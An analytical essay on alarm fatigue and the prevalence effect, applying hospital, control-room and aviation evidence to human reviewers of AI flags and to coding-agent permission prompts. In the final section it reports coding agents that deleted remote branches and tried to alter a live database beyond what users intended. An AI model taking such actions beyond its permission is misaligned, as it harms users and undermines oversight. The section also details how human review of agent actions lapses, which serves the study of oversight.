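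Feedback makes it harder to predict how reviewers of value concepts will behave. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Reviewers of care requests seldom get such feedback. In some experiments where people sorted items without feedback, they did the opposite, stretching a category to cover borderline cases as it became rare. The category "a conflict about what the patient wants" has many borderline cases, so a reviewer might overlook breakdowns or begin to see them in sound requests. No experiment on flags of this kind has established which is more common.

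### Time on watch

In 1948 Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of vigilance, in which people watched for occasional brief signals over a long session. In one version, the signal was a double step by a clock hand that otherwise moved one step at a time. People detected fewer signals as the session went on. Klein and Feltmate's history of the subject, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), reports that the decline was robust after the first half hour. The decline often begins earlier, and *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that it typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

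Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A later experimenter found that 30-second interruptions every five minutes also greatly reduced the decline.

Researchers still disagree about what changes as people keep watching for signals. People may become less able to distinguish signals from everything else, or more reluctant to report a signal, as they do when targets are rare. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. Over time, people reported fewer real targets and made fewer false reports, while their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets held steady. The drop in reporting was larger when targets were rare, so low precision and long shifts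 may worsen each other's effects.

Other experiments did find a loss of ability. Another, simpler explanation is that people stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate point out that a spell without responses is hard to distinguish in the data from the other two changes. Such lapses may also explain some of the prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials, and traced most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

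The time course in these experiments probably doesn't apply directly to reviewing care requests. The clock signal is gone once the hand makes its double step, while a flagged request stays on the screen until someone deals with it. A tired reviewer can therefore reread the request, but isn't required to.

### More reviewers or better flags

A health system that found its reviewers approving by rote might hire more of them. Suppose each flag takes one minute to examine:

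| Arrangement | Flags per reviewer a day | Time needed per reviewer | Real breakdowns per reviewer a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, middle threshold | 509 | 8.5 hours | 9.5 | 1.9% |
| Ten reviewers, middle threshold | 51 | 51 minutes | about 1 | 1.9% |
| One reviewer, strictest threshold | 80 | 80 minutes | 8 | 10% |

Ten reviewers would solve the workload problem, and with a break or two they could avoid most of the decline over time. This should also help with the cry-wolf effect, since people in the chemical plant checked poor alarms when they had time. But each reviewer would still find about one real breakdown in 51 flags, so the prevalence effect would remain. It might be harder to counter, because each person would have only about one real case a day to learn from.

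The strictest threshold should weaken the prevalence effect and make the flags more believable, but the detector itself then misses two breakdowns a day instead of one every two days. If no more accurate detector is available, the operator can mix known breakdowns into the queue and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. This resembles the one method that worked for Wolfe's group.

### The case for quick approval

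So far, rote approval has looked like a failure, but it can also be a sensible use of attention. Let p be the precision of the flags, q the chance that a careful look reveals a real breakdown, L the loss if the breakdown goes through, and c the cost of the look. Examining a flag is worthwhile when

p·q·L > c

If 1% of flags are real and a one-minute check always catches a real breakdown, checking flags saves time only when a missed breakdown would take up more than 100 minutes of the reviewer's time. If a breakdown only led to a misdirected appointment letter that took half an hour to put right, the reviewer should approve every flagged case unchecked and spend the time on something more useful. Manzey and colleagues similarly argue that when most alarms are false and nobody can check them, ignoring them can be the rational way to get the most decisions right, though they add that it is not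 rational with respect to safety.

People who work with AI report similar habits. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), users said they checked important work more closely than trivial work, and checked less once an AI system had done well for a while.

The same inequality gives the opposite answer when L is large. Even if letting a woman die against her wishes were only as bad as losing 1,000 hours of a reviewer's work, which is surely too low, a flag with a 1% chance of being such a case would deserve up to ten hours of attention. The reviewer's own L may also differ from the patient's. The reviewer loses the minute spent on a flag, but a missed breakdown harms someone else, and the reviewer may never learn of it.

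People give some weight to the stakes. In the chemical plant, the students whose alarms were 90% false checked before ignoring an alarm, while those whose alarms were 90% true often acted without checking. Both groups faced the same 10% risk of error and the same penalty for it, but they seemed to regard a missed fault as worse than a needless correction.

But knowing the stakes may not be enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets improved detection, but that frequency had the stronger effect when the two conflicted. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, searchers have little voluntary control over the prevalence effect, even if they tell themselves that the target is important. Reviewers may therefore fail to check each flag carefully even when they have decided to.

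Reviewers also don't always know when their attention has slipped. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes that the available checks did not reveal. Participants often missed these mistakes while feeling confident. They did better right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, resolving 12 of 24 hidden defects, but they resolved only one of 11 if a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but such a rapid return to trust doesn't look much like a considered judgement about whether checking is worthwhile. At the care agent's middle setting, a reviewer would deal with about 50 false alarms between real breakdowns.

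When nobody can check an alarm and a miss is far worse than a false alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend taking the choice of whether to respond away from the operator. Airline pilots, for example, must respond to every collision warning, whether or not they believe it. This rule works because a supervisor can see whether the pilot changed course. A health system could also require its reviewers to open all 509 flagged requests, but it could much less easily tell whether they had thought about them.

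## Evidence from hospitals, control rooms and warning services

The students who ignored alarms in the simulated chemical plant knew that nobody could get hurt. Researchers have also studied how people respond to the potentially life-saving alarms used by hospitals, refineries and weather services. Most hospital alarms need no action, but the evidence that this slows staff responses is thinner than the widespread concern about alarm fatigue suggests. Researchers who looked for a cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers did not find one.

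### A month of alarms in intensive care

In March 2013, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in the medical centre's five adult intensive care units. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes.

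Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. They examined seven electrical traces of the heartbeat, along with blood pressure and oxygen readings where available, and concluded that 88.8% of the alarms were false. Even brushing teeth can disturb the signal enough to look like a deadly rhythm. On a sample of 300 alarms, pairs of judges agreed 95% of the time, and only 15 alarms in the full set remained undecided.

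The alarms' precision was therefore about 11%, close to that of the care agent's detector at its strictest setting. But a few patients strongly affected the totals. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal on most of the traces, accounted for 45% of the judged alarms. Another patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. Nobody changed the limit, and that patient's monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

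Even a true alarm may need no action. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm, the judges confirmed 502. Guidelines call for drug treatment only when the rhythm lasts at least 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended every episode, only 12 of the confirmed alarms were for episodes that long. Precision was therefore 13% for detecting the rhythm but 0.3% for identifying patients who needed treatment. Those 12 alarms came from six patients, five of whom died.

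Flags on value concepts have the same ambiguity. A concept may have split into two readings that lead to the same treatment, in which case the reviewer has nothing to decide. To measure precision, an operator has to choose whether a flag is correct whenever the concept has split, or only when the split requires a decision.

Alarm fatigue became a public issue in 2010, when a patient died at a prominent American hospital after repeated alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. The US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services investigated and concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The nurses' recollections make that conclusion plausible, but a single death cannot show how often alarm fatigue causes staff to miss alarms.

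### Alarm counts and response times

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) tested whether earlier alarms affect the response to later ones. Video cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital recorded 36 nurses over 210 hours. The researchers called an alarm actionable if it led to an intervention or a bedside consultation, or should have done. Of the alarms for clinical conditions, 13% were actionable in intensive care and 1% on a general ward.

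The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, and timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms for the same child in the previous two hours:

| Non-actionable alarms in the past two hours | Modelled response, intensive care | Modelled response, ward |
|---|---|---|
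| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The raw figures for the ward are mixed. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, nurses responded to half of the new alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the group with the fewest alarms. But they took 58 minutes to respond to three quarters of the new alarms, compared with 18 minutes in the group with the fewest. An operator who monitored only the median time to handle a flag could miss this kind of delay.

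The study was too small to rule out explanations other than fatigue. The researchers could not adjust for the nurses' workload or for how ill the children were. A nurse may also have good reason to wait if a child's monitor has sounded all morning and the child was fine a few minutes ago.

A larger study by the same group did not find a link between the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours and how quickly nurses responded. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, it covered 551 hours of care for 100 children, and only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, a precision of 0.4%. This is lower than the care agent's precision at its most sensitive setting. Nurses took a median of 10.4 minutes to respond, after adjustment for other factors. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response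 time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary from a US health agency, nevertheless treats these figures as a reason to address alarm fatigue. Nurses responded sooner when the alarm signalled a lethal rhythm or when an earlier alarm for the same child had required help, and they became slower as their shift went on.

Reviews of the wider literature also give the link only modest support. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) covers 24 observational studies of hospital monitor alarms. The share of actionable alarms ranged from under 1% to 36%. Only two of the studies tested whether nurses respond more slowly when they face more alarms. One was the first video study. In the other, on an adult ward, nurses took 58 seconds to respond to patients in the quarter with the most alarms and 45 seconds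 for those in the quarter with the fewest. That study found no link between response time and the number of false alarms, so the delay may have come from workload rather than distrust.

Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. Researchers had mostly measured it with questionnaires, and only six of the studies observed behaviour or measured alarms directly. Questionnaires can show that alarms wear nurses down, but not whether those nurses miss more emergencies.

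Recent data from Sweden suggest that staff keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms even when alarms are frequent. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025), Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe clinical alarms after a median of 132 seconds. The researchers estimated that another 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the response time for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the less severe ones.

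This is some of the best evidence that people can work among constant alarms and still respond to the urgent ones. However, the researchers timed how long staff took to press a button on the monitor. They could not tell which alarms were true or what staff did next for the patient. The eleven-second response might reflect prompt care, or staff might have pressed the button by rote. In interviews, some staff thought that frequent alarms delayed the response to real problems, while others thought colleagues still reacted quickly to severe alarms.

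### Reminders on a doctor's screen

Messages on a doctor's screen are more like the care agent's flags than bedside alarms are, because the doctor has to read each message and make a decision about one patient. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) uses the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, they received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccines, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

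The chance that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year rose by five percentage points. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. The results for drug warnings were less clear, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further.

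Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people get used to an alert. They followed six new reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance. In an earlier study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients to a clinical trial did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The results may differ because a reminder about a vaccine helps the patient being seen, while a recruitment alert mainly helps someone else's research.

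These figures measure how often doctors accept alerts, not whether they are right to do so. Doctors often have good reasons to override an alert, such as having seen it before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) describes alerts about painkillers that may not suit a patient's genes. Doctors became more likely to override with each further alert, perhaps because many of the patients had already taken the drug without trouble. The researchers suggest letting doctors "snooze" such an alert for a year.

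For the care agent, a snooze would remove many repeated flags but could also suppress an important one. Suppose the detector flags the directive of the woman with dementia while she is well, and a reviewer correctly decides that nothing needs doing. A one-year snooze on that directive would then suppress the flag if she caught pneumonia within the year. A safer rule would end the snooze whenever her health or the treatment being considered changes.

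A lack of complaints doesn't show that alerts are working. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some hospital staff reported little fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

### Wider limits and longer delays

Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms by widening a monitor's limits, for example by letting a patient's oxygen fall further before the alarm sounds. This is the same as raising a detector's threshold. They can also make the monitor wait a few seconds to see whether the reading recovers. Paine and colleagues reviewed eight studies of changes like these, of which five measured effects on patients:

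| Change | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen limit of 85% instead of 90% in a recovery room (randomised) | 61% fewer | 6% had low oxygen for over a minute, compared with 2% |
| Disposable heart-monitor wires (randomised) | 29% fewer signal-failure alarms | No adverse outcomes |
| Wider limits and delays, with oxygen monitoring for every patient on a ward | 4 per patient per day afterwards, with no earlier count | Rescue events fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges |
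| Wider limits, delays, daily electrode changes and earlier removal of monitors on a children's ward | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed acute deterioration |

The recovery-room trial is the clearest test of changing an alarm threshold because it changed nothing else and assigned patients at random. The lower limit removed most alarms, but three times as many patients spent over a minute with low oxygen. The ward studies had better results for patients, but they made several changes at once and did not assign patients at random. In the study that monitored every patient, the extra monitoring may have helped patients more than the wider limits did.

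A delay can work better than a wider limit because it also takes into account whether the problem lasts. A certain change in the heart trace can signal poor blood supply, but only if it lasts at least a minute. In one UCSF heart unit, 80% of the alarms for this change ended within 30 seconds. The recovery-room researchers calculated that a 15-second delay would have reduced alarms about as much as the lower oxygen limit. But it would have slowed detection of sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

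*Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates* (Mammone, 2014) compared two neuroscience intensive care units. A lower oxygen limit combined with a longer delay reduced oxygen alarms in one unit, while oxygen alarms rose in the other. Daily skin preparation and better electrodes did not reduce false heart-rhythm alarms, although an earlier study without a control group had attributed a 46% drop in alarms to daily electrode changes.

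Setting alarm limits according to context can also remove alarms without hiding the cases that matter. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) examined oxygen alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborns. Most out-of-range readings were above the upper limit of 95%. A high reading is a warning in a premature baby receiving extra oxygen, because too much oxygen can damage the eyes, but it is reassuring in a baby breathing ordinary air. The researchers recommend keeping the upper limit for the first group and removing it for the second.

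Busy nurses may not adjust alarm limits themselves. In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) tried software that suggests new limits after a nurse has silenced the same alarm several times. The alarms it targeted fell by only 4.7%, and oxygen alarms did not change, but fewer nurses reported seeing someone ignore an important alarm. The study had no control group, and two of its researchers worked for the manufacturer. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026), nurses who received a reminder adjusted limits more often than a control group.

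*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether hospitals could manage with far fewer of the alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Earlier observations had found that 52% of these alarms were false. Eighteen wards in Melbourne either cut back on the alarms or tried to stop using them, at times chosen at random. Before the trial, a committee of hospital managers and clinicians had decided that the alarms were worth their cost only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 patient-days.

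Wards that cut back on alarms had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 patient-days, and the upper confidence limit was just below two, the committee's maximum acceptable increase. Wards that tried to stop using them had an estimated 0.90 more falls, with an upper confidence limit of 3.68, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable increase. Many wards also failed to follow the plan. Those told to stop had no alarms in use in only 29 of 45 monthly records. The trial narrowly supports using fewer of these alarms but does not establish whether wards can safely do without them.

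Another approach is to make an alert difficult to ignore. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a near "hard stop" that blocked doctors from prescribing a blood thinner together with a certain antibiotic. Doctors complied far more often than with an ordinary warning, but the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) notes the risk of such delays, but also notes that only alerts that interrupt the doctor have support from randomised trials.

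Two reviews reach different conclusions about how much alarm management has helped patients. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reports that programmes combining several measures are associated with fewer non-actionable alarms and safer monitoring. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) finds little direct evidence that such strategies improve patient safety or the detection of problems, and reports that it is uncertain whether the gains last. The second, more cautious conclusion fits the trials better, because hospitals have repeatedly reduced alarms but have seldom measured whether staff then catch more emergencies.

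### Control rooms

In a control room, even true alarms can be useless if they arrive too quickly. On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel with no way out. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, one every 2.4 seconds. The system had labelled 87% of its alarms high priority, so the labels did little to help the operators decide what to read first.

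Industry bodies have since published limits on alarm rates. EEMUA 191, a guide from the British-based Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, treats an average of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable in normal running, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA 18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, puts the most an operator can manage at about two alarms every ten minutes on average, and counts more than ten in ten minutes as an alarm flood.

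At one flag every ten minutes, a reviewer would handle 48 in an eight-hour shift. The care agent's operator would need 11 reviewers for the 509 daily flags at the middle setting and two for the 80 at the strictest. These limits come mainly from engineers' experience, and no experiment has shown that operators start to miss alarms at a particular rate. The limits also apply only to the number of alarms, so 48 flags a day would be acceptable even if 47 were false.

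Both documents use the word "alarm" only for events that require an operator to respond. A signal that needs no response belongs in a log or on a display. If the care agent's operator cannot say what a reviewer should do about a certain kind of flag, that kind of flag probably should not interrupt anyone.

People who are tired of nuisance alarms sometimes switch them off. Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill while approaching Guam on 6 August 1997, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. The airport's radar system included a warning for aircraft that flew too low, but the US Federal Aviation Administration had disabled it across almost the whole area it covered to stop nuisance alerts. In its accident report, the National Transportation Safety Board calculated that the system would otherwise have alerted a controller 64 seconds before the crash. The Board gave the crew's handling of the approach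 as the main cause and the disabled warning as a contributing factor.

Hospital staff sometimes turn off alarms or change their limits. In *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* (2025), researchers saw nurses set limits to extreme values or turn alarms off to stop the beeping. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies, and staff had sometimes disabled the alarms on purpose. A detector designed to be very sensitive may therefore catch nothing in practice if the people who receive its flags can change its threshold.

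Computer-security flags take even more judgement to sort. For the 2022 study *99% False Positives*, Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners said that their tools raised many false alarms, which they had to check by hand. But they attributed most of these to what the study calls benign triggers, which are unusual events that the tool correctly detected but that had a legitimate explanation. For example, an employee might log in from abroad while on holiday. The hearing-aid request is similar, since the patient's file really was unusual. To dismiss such a flag quickly, a reviewer needs to know about the patient much more than how the detector works.

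### Controllers and tornado warnings

The best-known evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control, where a computer alerts controllers when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues published an analysis of 495 such alerts from five US control centres. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with centres ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they left more true alerts unanswered or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

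These controllers had advantages that a reviewer of care requests lacks. They watch the traffic continuously, so an alert usually concerns aircraft they already know about, and they can judge it within seconds. A false alert may also make sense to them, because the two aircraft were in fact flying towards each other. More than half of the alerts were true, which is well above the precision at which people slowed down in the experiment by Getty and colleagues. Most hospital alarms and all three settings of the care agent's detector have a precision below that level.

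Studies of tornado warnings disagree about the effect of false alarms. About three quarters of US tornado warnings have been false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of local warnings that had been false. Other things being equal, a rise of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They estimated that the harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of earlier warnings, so forecasters could not expect to save lives by catching more tornadoes if that also meant more false alarms.

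Later surveys asked people what they did, or would do, when they received a warning. In 2015, Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported that people in counties with a higher share of false alarms were less likely to take protective action. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found no such link in surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates did not match their county's record.

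The Lim result makes the cry-wolf explanation harder to accept, because people can hardly lose faith in warnings over a false-alarm record they don't know. Counties with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways that affect casualties, such as housing or the time of day when tornadoes strike. Surveys, however, rely on self-reports, while deaths and injuries are real outcomes. People might also react to a few memorable false alarms even if they can't estimate how common false alarms are.

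At the middle setting, a care reviewer sees hundreds of flags a day and quickly learns that nearly all of them are false, while a family hears only a few tornado warnings a year. The hospital studies are therefore a better guide to what reviewers will do, although they are also the ones that disagree about whether false alarms slow people down.

### Flags without a waveform

All of this research depends on checking later whether an alarm was right. The judges at UCSF could settle 94% of the alarms from the heart traces alone. Radar tracks show whether two aircraft were on course to come too close, and a tornado leaves damage. A request that involves a broken concept, like that of the woman with dementia and pneumonia, leaves no such record to check an alarm against.

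An operator could give the same flagged request to several reviewers who work separately. If they all understand the case but disagree about what the patient wants, that is evidence that the concept has broken down. When two judges disagreed at UCSF, one of them had probably misread a trace, but reviewers applying a value concept may disagree even though both have read the file correctly. Agreement is harder to interpret, because reviewers who approve everything by rote will also agree.

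Some of the most effective hospital remedies don't carry over to detectors of concept breakdown. A short delay works for monitors because many readings return to normal within seconds, but a conflict between a directive and a patient's present wishes does not go away after 15 seconds. A longer wait might help if a relative or a missing document could settle the question, though the patient may need treatment in the meantime. Limits that depend on the patient's situation should carry over better. So should a ranking by severity like the one in the Swedish emergency departments, if the detector can estimate how much harm the wrong interpretation would do.

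The Melbourne trial would be hard to repeat with the care agent's detector. The trial's committee could say in advance how many extra falls it would accept, because staff notice and record falls. If the agent's operator turned down the detector for a month, most of the breakdowns it missed would look like ordinary completed requests.

Rote approval makes the problem worse because it also distorts the record an operator would use to adjust the detector. When a nurse ignores a true alarm, the patient usually gets worse and someone finds out, but a reviewer who approves a flagged request without reading it leaves the same log entry as a false alarm would, a flag that needed no action. An operator who relied on that log would conclude that the detector was too sensitive and raise the threshold.

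## Approval prompts for AI agents

The closest existing parallel to the care agent's flags is the permission prompt of a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a software developer's computer. Many coding agents pause before an action to get the developer's approval. Like a care reviewer, the developer can examine the request or simply approve it.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to request approval by default for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. No detector picked out suspicious actions, so a routine test run produced a prompt just as deleting a database would. The care agent would behave much the same way if its threshold were at its lowest setting.

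Some of these prompts are very important. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a remote server. Another agent tried to alter the structure of a live database. Both were trying to help but went further than their users intended.

### One dangerous command

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would by default stop asking many users to approve each action and let an automated classifier approve or block it instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on how well people review approval prompts.

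The company paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

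Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Their decisions overlapped as follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having the testers review every command alongside the classifier would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

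Testers also refused less often as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline in refusals fits the 2026 modelling study *Oversight Has a Capacity*, which treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that routine requests use up. It also fits the prevalence effect. One dangerous command after 50 ordinary ones gives the prompts a precision of about 2%, almost the same as the 1.9% that the care agent's reviewers face at the middle setting.

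Some of the drop may reflect differences between testers. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If the moment wasn't random, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest and read least from the start.

The testers also had little reason to care what a command did, because they were working in someone else's test environment and would lose nothing if a file was deleted. Approving everything could therefore have been a sensible way to finish the job. A developer whose own work was at risk would probably have refused more often. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were plainly dangerous. Both should have made refusals more likely than in ordinary work.

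Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the result while promoting it. It didn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the same sessions. The comparison is incomplete without those figures, because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constantly asking people to click "OK" does not make them behave safely, but pointed out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

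The 13.6% figure is therefore a rough guide to how developers behave on real projects, but personal stakes would have to raise it enormously for review to be dependable. If the care agent's reviewers performed like the testers, they would stop about one of the nine or ten real breakdowns flagged each day.

### Reading a 97% approval rate

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March. The company interprets the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. It may be right, but the approval rate alone cannot show this, because most of the commands deserve approval.

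Suppose users should refuse one command in 100. A developer who reviewed every prompt without error would approve 99% of them, and one who approved everything unread would approve 100%. The actual approval rate of 97% is lower than both. To distinguish careful review from rote approval, researchers have to know which commands were bad and count how many of the bad ones users approved, as the experiment did.

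Claude Code's users reject about 3% of ordinary prompts, while testers late in a session refused about 5% of dangerous ones. If the testers treated ordinary prompts as those users do, then by that stage they were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for commands, so they aren't approving everything out of habit. This doesn't mean they should reject more commands, because a plan contains more to disagree with, and rejecting it may just be a way to ask for changes. A plan may also be easier to judge because it describes what the agent is trying to achieve, whereas a command is only one step.

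Users may also approve a command because they plan to watch the work and step in if something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes experienced users who let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, which is consistent with this approach. It can be reasonable for code, where a developer can often restore an earlier version, but a care reviewer who approved the refusal of antibiotics might have no later chance to step in.

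Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users have at some point worked in that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% have written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and nearly all of them have a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost any code.

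These figures are better evidence that people find the prompts a burden than the approval rate is, because changing a setting takes a deliberate choice. That choice can be sound, for instance when the agent is working on a disposable copy of a project. But nobody then sees the prompts, just as nobody saw the low-altitude warnings that the aviation authority had disabled at Guam.

The 97% approval rate leaves out the users most tired of prompts, because they have switched them off. Users who approve routine commands in advance also see fewer prompts. The remaining prompts should therefore go to more patient people and concern riskier actions, yet users still approve nearly all of them, which makes the 97% somewhat more worrying than it first appears.

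### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two forms of review on real work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's working database.

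Of the sessions where people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions where the classifier decided. Manual approval did worse at every severity level the company tested.

Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects and real losses. But users were not randomly assigned to a form of review, so those who chose the classifier may have worked on safer projects or given clearer instructions. A model also did the grading, and it may have erred more often on one kind of session than the other.

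The percentages are also hard to compare because each is a share of flagged sessions only. Suppose that manual review and the classifier each led to 24 seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, and that the safety systems flagged all of them. If the systems flagged 381 of every 10,000 manual sessions, the harmful share would be 6.3%. If they flagged 1,000 of every 10,000 classifier sessions, it would be 2.4%. The two forms of review would be equally safe, and the whole gap would come from false alarms in the company's own monitoring. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published percentages cannot rule it out. The experiment is stronger evidence because every command in it was dangerous and the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

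Anthropic still advises users to personally review any high-stakes changes the agent makes to live systems. This advice is compatible with its experiment if people review a few important actions more carefully than a long run of routine ones, but the experiment did not test whether they do.

### Accounts from outside the company

Developers describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a group of 16 people, of whom three said they read prompts carefully and 13 said they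 used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away.

Others still try to read the prompts. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges. If the testers in Anthropic's experiment had the same habit, it did not help most of them. The surveyed practitioners may be more careful with their own machines, or they may overestimate how careful they are. The survey cannot show which, because Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media and did not observe them at work.

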